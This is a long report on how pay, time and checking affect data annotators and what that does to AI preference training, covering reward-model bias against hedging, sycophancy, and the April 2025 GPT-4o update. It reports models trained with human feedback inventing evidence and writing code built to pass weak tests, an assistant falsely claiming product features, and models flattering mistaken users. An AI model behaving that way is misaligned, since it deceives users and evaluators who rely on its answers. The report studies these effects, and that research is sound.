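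After two years, pupils in the incentive schools were ahead by 0.27 SD in maths and 0.17 SD in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 SD in science and 0.18 SD in social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. By the second year, teachers knew that pupils would be tested in these extra subjects and that the results would not affect their pay. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) covers five years of the programme. Pupils who had spent all of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 SD in maths and 0.35 SD in language, and by 0.52 SD in science and 0.30 SD in social studies.

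As in Kenya, the bonuses did not improve attendance, and classroom observers noticed no difference in teaching. But 64% of teachers in incentive schools reported preparing pupils for the tests, compared with 32% elsewhere, and they were about twice as likely to mention practice tests. Indian teachers also taught to the test, then, but their pupils seem to have learned something from it. They did better on new questions, questions without multiple choice, and questions that presented a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way.

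Part of the explanation is that learning one school subject helps pupils learn others. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that once they accounted for pupils' progress in maths and language, being in an incentive school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores. Progress in language mattered most for social studies, presumably because children who read better can understand more of the textbook and the questions. In the multitask model's terms, the rewarded and unrewarded subjects were complements.

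The bonus formula probably mattered too. An Indian teacher could earn a little more from almost any improvement, but a Kenyan school far from winning a prize had little reason to try. Kenyan schools could also gain by getting reluctant pupils to sit the exam, which takes less work than teaching them fractions. After two years, individual bonuses in India had raised scores by 0.28 SD and school-wide ones by only 0.15 SD, about the same as the gain on Kenya's district exams. Teachers in both countries were absent a fifth to a quarter of the time, so low effort at the start can't by itself explain the difference between the countries.

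The two results may also be more similar than they look, because the Kenyan estimate for the charity's exams is consistent with a gain as large as the one in Indian science. Glewwe and colleagues also point out that test-taking practice may have helped Indian pupils in the subjects without bonuses.

A trial in 216 primary schools in western China gives better evidence that the pay formula matters, because it varied the formula and kept the range of prizes the same. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015) ranked maths teachers in three ways and paid them by rank. Ranking teachers by their class's average score, or by its average gain over the year, had no significant effect on learning. The third method, pay-for-percentile, compares each pupil with others who started at a similar level, so any child's progress counts. It raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations,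 and teachers covered more of the curriculum and harder parts of it. These results come from a preliminary draft. Trials of performance pay in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning.

### Inflated scores in Chicago

Chicago made pupils repeat a year if their test scores were low, and put their schools and teachers on probation. Brian Jacob's 2005 study, which Glewwe and colleagues summarise, found that scores rose, mostly in the skills the test required. Some schools also raised their results by moving more pupils into special education. Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that 4–5% of the city's elementary school teachers helped pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after low scores began to carry these penalties. In Kentucky, the education researcher Daniel Koretz found gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, and much smaller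 gains on another test.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman blame many of the harms in Chicago on its cut-off scores. With a cut-off, a teacher gains most from pupils just below the line and nothing from those far above or below it. In their own study, they avoided cut-offs where they could, and outside teams ran and marked the tests. Two cases of cheating were still found in the second year.

When a platform suspends anyone who scores below, say, 85% on gold questions, an annotator at 84% has a strong reason to find out which items are gold, perhaps by comparing notes with other annotators. A buyer could look for groups of annotators who do well on exactly the same gold questions and badly on other items, much as Jacob and Levitt looked for runs of questions that a whole class had answered correctly.

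### Clock parts and charity envelopes

Factory work allows a more direct test, because an inspector can count the faults in a finished product. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, experimented with 126 workers at five firms in south-east China, doing jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. Managers recorded each worker's output, but inspected no more than 5% of the units and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every unit and trace it to its maker.

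After a period on normal pay, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day with only a letter of encouragement, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. Output was 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate was 72% higher. The absolute decline in quality was small, as average defect rates were 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Workers still produced more sound units with the bonus, so it might suit a firm that can tolerate a few more faulty clocks.

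Among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced just 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their fastest pace. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages. The firms had chosen their own wage systems, so other differences between the factories may have contributed to these results.

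Temporary workers in Chicago behaved differently. For *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired people through an agency for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. The workers had to match each letter with its address label, add the right enclosures and check the address against a long list. In the relevant comparison, 35 people earned $9 an hour and 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. According to the multitask model, the second group should have hurried and made more mistakes.

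Serious errors, such as sending one household's letter to another, fell from 3.4 to 0.3 per hundred envelopes, though the difference is only marginally significant after adjusting for workers' backgrounds. Errors in the tedious address check fell from 49 to 20 per hundred. Both groups packed 13 or 14 envelopes an hour.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers took the piece rate as a sign of close supervision. An employer who pays per envelope has to count the envelopes, and one who does that may well be checking their contents too. The workers were new and couldn't tell whether this employer was. In a laboratory version of the experiment, students played managers and workers. In some sessions the manager chose how to pay. In others everyone knew that a computer had chosen, so the workers couldn't infer from the choice how closely the manager could check. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues conclude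 that the students' behaviour supports their explanation.

The envelope experiment is weaker evidence against drift than it appears. The piece rate didn't make anyone work faster, so it put little pressure on quality. People on the piece rate also earned about $10.60 an hour, and may have taken more care in return for the better pay. A separate experiment with higher hourly wages led Al-Ubaydli and colleagues to doubt that explanation.

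### Online piecework

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, is the closest of these workplaces to data annotation. In two experiments there in 2009, Mason and Watts varied how much they paid for each task and let workers decide how many to do. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. But paying by quota, only for each completed block of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

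Mason and Watts paid the same for good and bad work, so they did not test a bonus for quality. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested one in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, using randomised experiments on several kinds of task. The bonus improved results only on tasks where trying harder could produce better work, and only if it was large enough for workers to notice. This supports the earlier point that a bonus for accuracy does little for an annotator who lacks the training to judge an item.

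Ho and colleagues also found signs that Mechanical Turk workers treat all pay as partly dependent on quality, because they expect requesters to reject very poor work. A requester who promises a fixed sum per label may therefore get some of the care that a bonus would produce. But workers have to guess what might lead to rejection, and they can more safely assume that it will follow from a visible fault, such as an empty box, than from a subtle factual error.

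John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared a range of social and financial incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. According to figures quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average, and the two best schemes added almost half a correct answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with each other, and the other also relied on their expectations of what their peers would answer. Social incentives had no measurable effect. Rewarding agreement works well when the obvious answer is correct, but it could lead annotators to repeat a mistake that most of them make.

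The risk of rejection may also affect which tasks people accept. Suppose one task pays 50 cents and requesters reject 2% of the work, while a harder one pays 60 cents and they reject 20%. On average, a worker earns 49 cents from the easy task and 48 cents from the hard one, so she does better with the easy task even before counting the extra time the hard one takes or the damage rejections do to her record. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, which compared volunteers with workers on several kinds of pay, found that Mechanical Turk's payment system creates indirect incentives and that a requester can use pay to trade quality for speed. But experimenters generally set the pay for people who have already taken a job, so they don't see which jobs those people passed over, and avoidance of hard tasks is less well tested than carelessness within a task.

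### When drift appeared, and how far annotation fits

Quality fell in the Chinese factories when managers could not trace a fault to the worker responsible. In an earlier experiment cited by Hong and colleagues, Tanjim Hossain and John List offered a similar bonus at one of the same factories for work whose quality managers could see, and quality did not fall. Academic referees responded similarly when a journal paid them for fast reports. Their recommendations to the editor were as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who unlike the editor did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

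Chatbot users don't know who the annotators are, but the platform can link every label to an account. When a reviewer finds a mistake, the buyer therefore knows whose it is, which should make spot checks more effective than the factories' inspections were. Tracing mistakes does little to prevent the kinds that reviewers don't look for, so buyers should expect drift mainly there, even on a platform that records every click.

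Short contracts could reduce drift or increase it. The envelope packers seem to have been careful partly because they didn't know how closely anyone would check. Kenyan teachers responded more strongly to the prizes in the second year, after the first award ceremony had shown some of them how the formula worked. Both cases suggest that drift grows as people learn how their work is checked and rewarded. An annotator on a new project may start out careful, and a buyer who tries out a bonus for two days could easily miss the drift. But annotators on short projects have less of a reputation to protect, and those who move between projects on the same platform may already know its checks when they start.

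The Chinese results suggest that the effect of a new bonus depends on how a buyer already pays. Annotators on an hourly wage probably have more room to speed up and become less careful than annotators on piece rates. If a buyer adds a speed bonus to a piece rate and quality doesn't decline, that doesn't show that the piece rate is harmless, because the annotators may have stopped looking things up long before the bonus.

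Unlike teachers, who see the same children every day, annotators never meet the people their work affects, such as the person who will one day ask a model about blood-pressure pills. None of these trials varied how close workers were to the people they served, and the Kenyan teachers' absences show that daily contact doesn't guarantee effort. But if distance does make annotators care less about the work, there is less voluntary effort for flat pay to preserve.

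Checking form probably helps annotators check truth in some tasks and hinders it in others. The skill rewarded in India was one pupils needed in their other subjects. The closest equivalent for annotators is quoting the source that settles a claim, and paying for this could improve labels well beyond the items a reviewer checks. Rewarding correct punctuation is more like rewarding Kenyan schools for getting pupils to take the exam.

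## How honesty drops out of preference labels

Annotators can reward honesty in their preference labels by favouring an answer because its claims are true, because it sounds no more confident than its accuracy warrants, because it admits ignorance, or because it corrects a mistaken user. Judging any of these takes more than a careful reading of the answer.

To reward true claims, an annotator has to look up each one. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), had 475 people research single sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Each person checked about 25 sentences an hour, and 75% of the verdicts matched high-quality reference labels. At that rate, checking two ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes, and about five of the twenty verdicts would be wrong.

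A reviewer can't tell from a single answer whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One in five answers given with 80% confidence should be wrong, so one wrong answer proves little. To check the match, the reviewer needs hundreds of answers, sorted by how confident they sound, and has to know whether each one is correct.

"I don't know" is honest if the model could not have answered the question. To check that, an annotator would have to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it answers correctly, but the annotator sees only that "I don't know" is less useful than the other answer. To reward a model for disagreeing with a user, the annotator has to notice what the user has assumed, which may be buried in the question, and then find out whether it is false.

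### Cheap errors and expensive refusals

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how different errors affect people's ratings of a text. They took 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they liked. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as a false claim, a broken format or a refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall mark.

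Refusals lowered an answer's score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less. Judging by how well annotators agreed about the same texts, refusals were also the easiest fault to see. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect, and 0.64 for factual errors.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators take shortcuts by judging what they can see at a glance. Their experiment fits that explanation but can't establish it. The people giving overall marks may have looked for false claims and missed them, or may not have minded one in a product description. Also, a different group recorded the errors, and unreliable records predict other people's marks less well. Disagreement about facts would therefore by itself make factual errors seem to lower the overall marks less than they did.

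The annotators were probably not just inattentive. The researchers mixed in texts written for a different request, and annotators rated these below the texts they were paired with more than 97% of the time. But annotators also found more factual errors in the mismatched texts, even though a summary of the wrong article can be accurate. Once they had decided a text was bad, they apparently saw faults of every kind in it.

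A second experiment tested the effect of tone by giving models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, though they concede that their labels are imperfect. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, mostly because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less, but the crowd workers thought they contained more. An annotator who looks a claim up doesn't need to go by its tone, so this result suggests that claims went unchecked, whether the annotators were unwilling or unable to check them.

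The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. An annotator could reasonably record this as a refusal. Admitting ignorance therefore risks putting an answer in the category that annotators spot most easily and penalize most.

### The penalty for hedging

Many honest answers are hedged with a phrase such as "I think it's", which puts them between a refusal and a flat assertion. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted such phrases in the public datasets behind one open reward model. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically confident ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones.

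The reward model's own bias was much larger. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that annotators would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did. The test used openings without answers attached, so it may exaggerate the effect on whole answers.

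The annotators may have had a good reason to mark down hedged texts. When Zhou and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If hedged texts in the datasets were also wrong more often, the annotators were partly rewarding accuracy. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to penalize hedging phrases themselves.

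Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that ambiguity by adding an opening that expressed doubt and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. They tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, all five tended to score the unhedged one higher, even though it is more misleading.

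Researchers can repair part of this damage without new labels. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers and subtracted it. The bias shrank in every model, and average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

Preference labels are only one reason models are reluctant to admit ignorance. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 100 and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. The paper attributes this both to human feedback that treats abstaining as unhelpful and to training on automatically checked answers, where abstaining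 usually earns no more than a wrong guess. Better preference labels would not remove the second cause.

Noticing a hedge takes no effort, so lack of effort can't fully explain why annotators penalize hedges. They may dislike hedges, in which case more time won't change their labels. Or they may treat a hedge as a sign of error because they haven't looked up the answer, in which case more time might help. Neither study asked annotators which it was.

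### Training that makes errors convincing

A company that trains a model on such labels also changes the answers that later annotators see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it.

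| Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading task: human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading task: votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming task: the two simplest tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests the students tried. When the researchers trained models on the true answers instead, the models' errors misled people far less.

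Lack of effort does not explain this well. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, though, most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage, so the three-minute limit left readers unable to judge.

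Longer time limits may not be enough. The human judgements behind the first row of the table came from people who worked without a time limit, and the model trained on them still became more misleading. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks can fail too, because the arguments that persuade an annotator can also persuade a reviewer.

In some tasks, raters couldn't check the facts even with unlimited time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers immediately. Customers could see prices but had to ask the assistant about everything else. Training made the assistant more likely to say that a product had a feature the customer wanted. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told the feature was missing. The model's internal estimates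 still distinguished true claims from false ones, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become indifferent to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. The study shows how rewarding satisfaction can affect a model when raters can't see the facts, but it doesn't show how annotators behave.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether annotators preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those differences to predict which answer annotators had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and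 annotators also favored truthful answers.

The same researchers then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a helpful correction and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, so pride can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, and they mostly erred because they couldn't tell which answer was true.

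Agreeing with a user is often right, so a count of agreeable answers is hard to interpret on its own. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore used a language model to judge how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

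| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers asked to judge as the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When ties are excluded, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally like flattery. The preference depends on who the annotators are, what they are asked about, and what instructions they get. But all three varied at once, so a buyer can't tell from this comparison which of them to copy.

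A mild preference can still have a large effect on the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. Suppose annotators choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects him 55% of the time. A reward model fits this by scoring agreement higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2 points

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β measures how hard the company pushes the model toward high scores. If the model originally agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, β = 10 raises that to 65%. If annotators had chosen agreement 45% of the time instead, the same training would have cut the model's agreement rate from 20% to about 3%.

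The reward model's scores depend on the average of these log-odds, so a few pairs in which annotators firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose annotators compare ten pairs of answers to the same question. In nine pairs, 55% choose agreement, but in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant, only 5% do. The average is then slightly below zero, and the reward model scores correction higher.

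Existing reward models do tilt toward agreeing with the user. For each question, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of questions, public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right without a user's suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Their repair worked poorly on this bias, unlike the bias against hedging, because removing it also made the models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right.

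Some of the preference for agreement reflects what people actually like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. They had little to look up, so neither laziness nor a lack of tools explains much of their preference. However, they were judging as users, and flattery may have less effect on a paid annotator reading about a stranger's quarrel.

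Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake being judged. The Meta figures offer mixed support. Chatbot Arena's users, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims, but the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF favoured it more overall. A buyer could test the conjecture cheaply by having the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers.

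### Changing the time, the tools or the pay

Apparently no one has published an experiment that randomly varied annotators' pay or time limits and measured how honest their preference labels were. Wen and colleagues offered everyone the same kind of bonus, so their results don't show what effect the bonus had. The closest test of pay is *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), which varied both instructions and pay in another kind of annotation. Clear rules raised accuracy at a lower labour cost than a monetary incentive did.

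The evidence about tools is better. After their first round, Jain and colleagues took 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about and gave different groups different amounts of help from it. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, while those who also saw its search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. Everyone could already search the web, so this help only made checking easier, which suggests that some of the earlier errors came from too little or poor searching. Showing people the fact-checker's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence made them less accurate than people working alone whenever the verdict was wrong.

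In a later round, the unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But the pace also fell, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across that round's experiments, so the raters may have improved partly because they took longer.

Time alone is a poor measure of care. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting an AI system's data entries spent 71 seconds on each of the first three and 48 on each of the rest. They caught spelling errors, such as swapped digits, most often, fixing 82% of them. Whether slower workers were more accurate depended on the analysis. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of people comparing chatbot answers. Longer reading times went with lower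 agreement, presumably because hard items take longer. The annotators re-read an answer in about half of all trials but rarely went back to the prompt, which is where a user's mistake would be.

### Symptoms in a dataset

A buyer can look for several of these patterns in labels already delivered. Each has a harmless explanation to rule out.

| Symptom | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Hedged answers lose to plain ones that make the same claim | The questions were easy, so the doubt was misplaced |
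| Answers that admit ignorance almost never win | The competing answers were mostly right |
| Annotators favour agreement as strongly when the user is wrong as when he is right | The agreeable answers were better written |
| Pairs full of checkable claims take no longer than other pairs | Both answers made the same claims, or the annotators knew the subject |
| Texts with an obvious fault also get marked as false | Weak models produce both kinds of fault |
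| Approval rises with each version of the model while its accuracy on outside tests stays flat | The new version is clearer or more complete |

Annotators who trust the same confident tone will agree with each other, so the buyer can't rely on agreement and needs a sample whose facts someone has checked. Hosking and colleagues made do with 300 examples for each type of error. The buyer can then compare the share of false claims that annotators missed in assertive answers with the share they missed in cautious ones. If the share is much larger for assertive answers, the annotators were probably judging truth by tone.

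## How help that matters later drops out, and what rubrics recover

A truthful answer can still be unhelpful. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to someone who is thinking of leaving a steady job to retrain as a nurse. She can confirm that both describe the training correctly by looking up every claim, but she can't find out that way which answer would leave the person better off in two years. Long-horizon helpfulness is the part of an answer's value that appears only after someone has acted on it.

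A program may pass every test today and still take a colleague a week to update next spring, because the model copied the same tax rule into nine files and the colleague has to find them all. Teaching has the same problem. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a paper on tutoring with language models, cites studies in which students asked the AI for answers, skipped the struggle that learning requires, and learned less. Developers often respond by instructing the tutor to give hints instead. But an annotator who compares a full solution with a hint sees that only the first solves the problem.

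An annotator can look up a fact before submitting a label, even if it takes a while, but can't yet find out whether a student will manage next week's problem alone. A bonus or a longer time limit doesn't change that. The annotator can only predict, and someone who has spent years repairing other people's code will probably predict better than someone who hasn't. Buyers can't easily wait for the outcome either. The contract Lambert describes lasts about six weeks, and by the time anyone can tell whether a piece of career advice worked, the company will probably have replaced the model that gave it.

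*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate preferences could harm people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of agency. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking such effects, including the loss of skills, and using the results in training. Researchers have mostly tested the more modest idea of asking for the rating later.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

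Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied shopping advice, as they did in *Machine Bullshit*. They start from the fact that a person who rates advice on the spot is rating a prediction, and the advice itself has shaped that prediction:

value when rated on the spot = Σ b(s)·U(s)

value when rated afterwards = Σ p(s)·U(s)

The variable s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the person fares in it. After reading the answer, the person assigns s the probability b(s), while p(s) is the probability from a source that the answer can't influence.

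In their shop, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying something unsuitable is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth 1 if it is the cheapest suitable option, and less if it costs more. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only plausible candidate has a one-in-five chance of having it. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it assures her that the set has 8K and she is 95% convinced, she buys it expecting 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but on average she gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If she rates the conversation as it ends, she will sincerely prefer the assurance.

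Their remedy is to simulate the consequences. A language model plays the shopper, decides what to buy, finds out whether the purchase met the requirement, and only then judges which of two assistants served it better. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't rely on the assistant's claims to determine the consequences, so an assistant can't improve its score by making a purchase sound better than it is.

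Liang and colleagues trained small models on 10,000 such comparisons. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real outcomes worsened and eventually fell below zero. With delayed ratings, both improved. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| Result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on delayed ratings |
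|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the second assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well people fared.

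However, the "future" in this experiment was a single fact that was already true during the conversation and that participants saw on their screens soon afterwards. The researchers also told participants what to want. The study is therefore better evidence about concealed facts than about slow consequences such as a student's progress. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation. The training labels came from a language model, so the study also didn't test how paid annotators would use the extra information.

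*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed people who acted on a model's answers in everyday life. They often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance, and the paper suggests that immediate ratings may overstate quality by rewarding fluency. But good advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, so a buyer judging a model by real outcomes would need many cases to learn much about it. People also see only what happened after the advice they took, not what the other answer would have led to.

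The user's next message is a faster source of hindsight. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets something longer, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer. Words that become less likely were probably part of the mistake, and training discourages them. This needs no annotator, but it captures only what users notice and mention before they leave, so it misses cases such as a student who gets a full solution and sees nothing to complain about.

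### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT are unpaid, and they have no timer and no vendor who might suspend them. If a model gets worse after training on their ratings, their pay can't be the reason. An OpenAI failure in 2025 therefore helps separate the effect of short-term feedback from the effect of pay.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

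OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's model of divided effort, giving weight to one quality leaves relatively less for the others.

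The tests before release favored the same easily visible qualities. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their warning was vague, and OpenAI went with the favorable numbers. It later called that the wrong decision.

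OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later committed to blocking releases based on qualitative warnings, even when user tests look good.

It isn't clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Users who click may also differ from those who don't. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, even a buyer with a perfect pay scheme could get a similar result by asking annotators for their first impressions.

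### The turn to tests and rubrics

Josh Dzieza reports in 科技迷M that by autumn 2025, people in the industry were increasingly worried that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can test a program by running it.

Training on tasks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its answer with the known solution or runs a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if it passes. Because no annotator judges the answer, a confident tone doesn't affect the reward. But the reward reflects only what the tests check. Code that calculates today's tax correctly can pass even if the rule now sits in nine files.

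Few other jobs have anything like a test suite. No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is any good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics. A language model can then grade any number of answers against each rubric.

Rubrics written by experts are expensive. *ProfBench* (2025), a test covering chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, contains just 80 tasks, with 7,347 human-written response-criterion pairs. Such collections stay small because each task takes a long time and few people have, for example, both a physics doctorate and industry experience. *PRBench* (2025) offers a larger public set of expert criteria for law and finance.

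Rubric writers face the same pressures to hurry as other annotators. One retail specialist told Dzieza that her time limit for writing a task that would defeat a model fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it, and then asked another whether the result sounded machine-written. With the shorter limit, the buyer got less of the retail knowledge it was paying for.

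### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple way to turn a rubric into a reward:

score = Σ w·c / Σ w

Each criterion has a weight w and a value c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls" are errors to avoid, and each one the answer avoids counts with a weight of 0.9.

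The rubric below is invented but uses their weights. The user forgot to take this morning's tablet of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Answer A is short and correct, while Answer B is longer and more thorough but includes a false statement about the drug.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablet now, unless the next one is nearly due | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
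| Says not to take two tablets at once | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist after several missed doses | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a way to remember the tablets | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids false statements about the drug | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **3.9** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77** |

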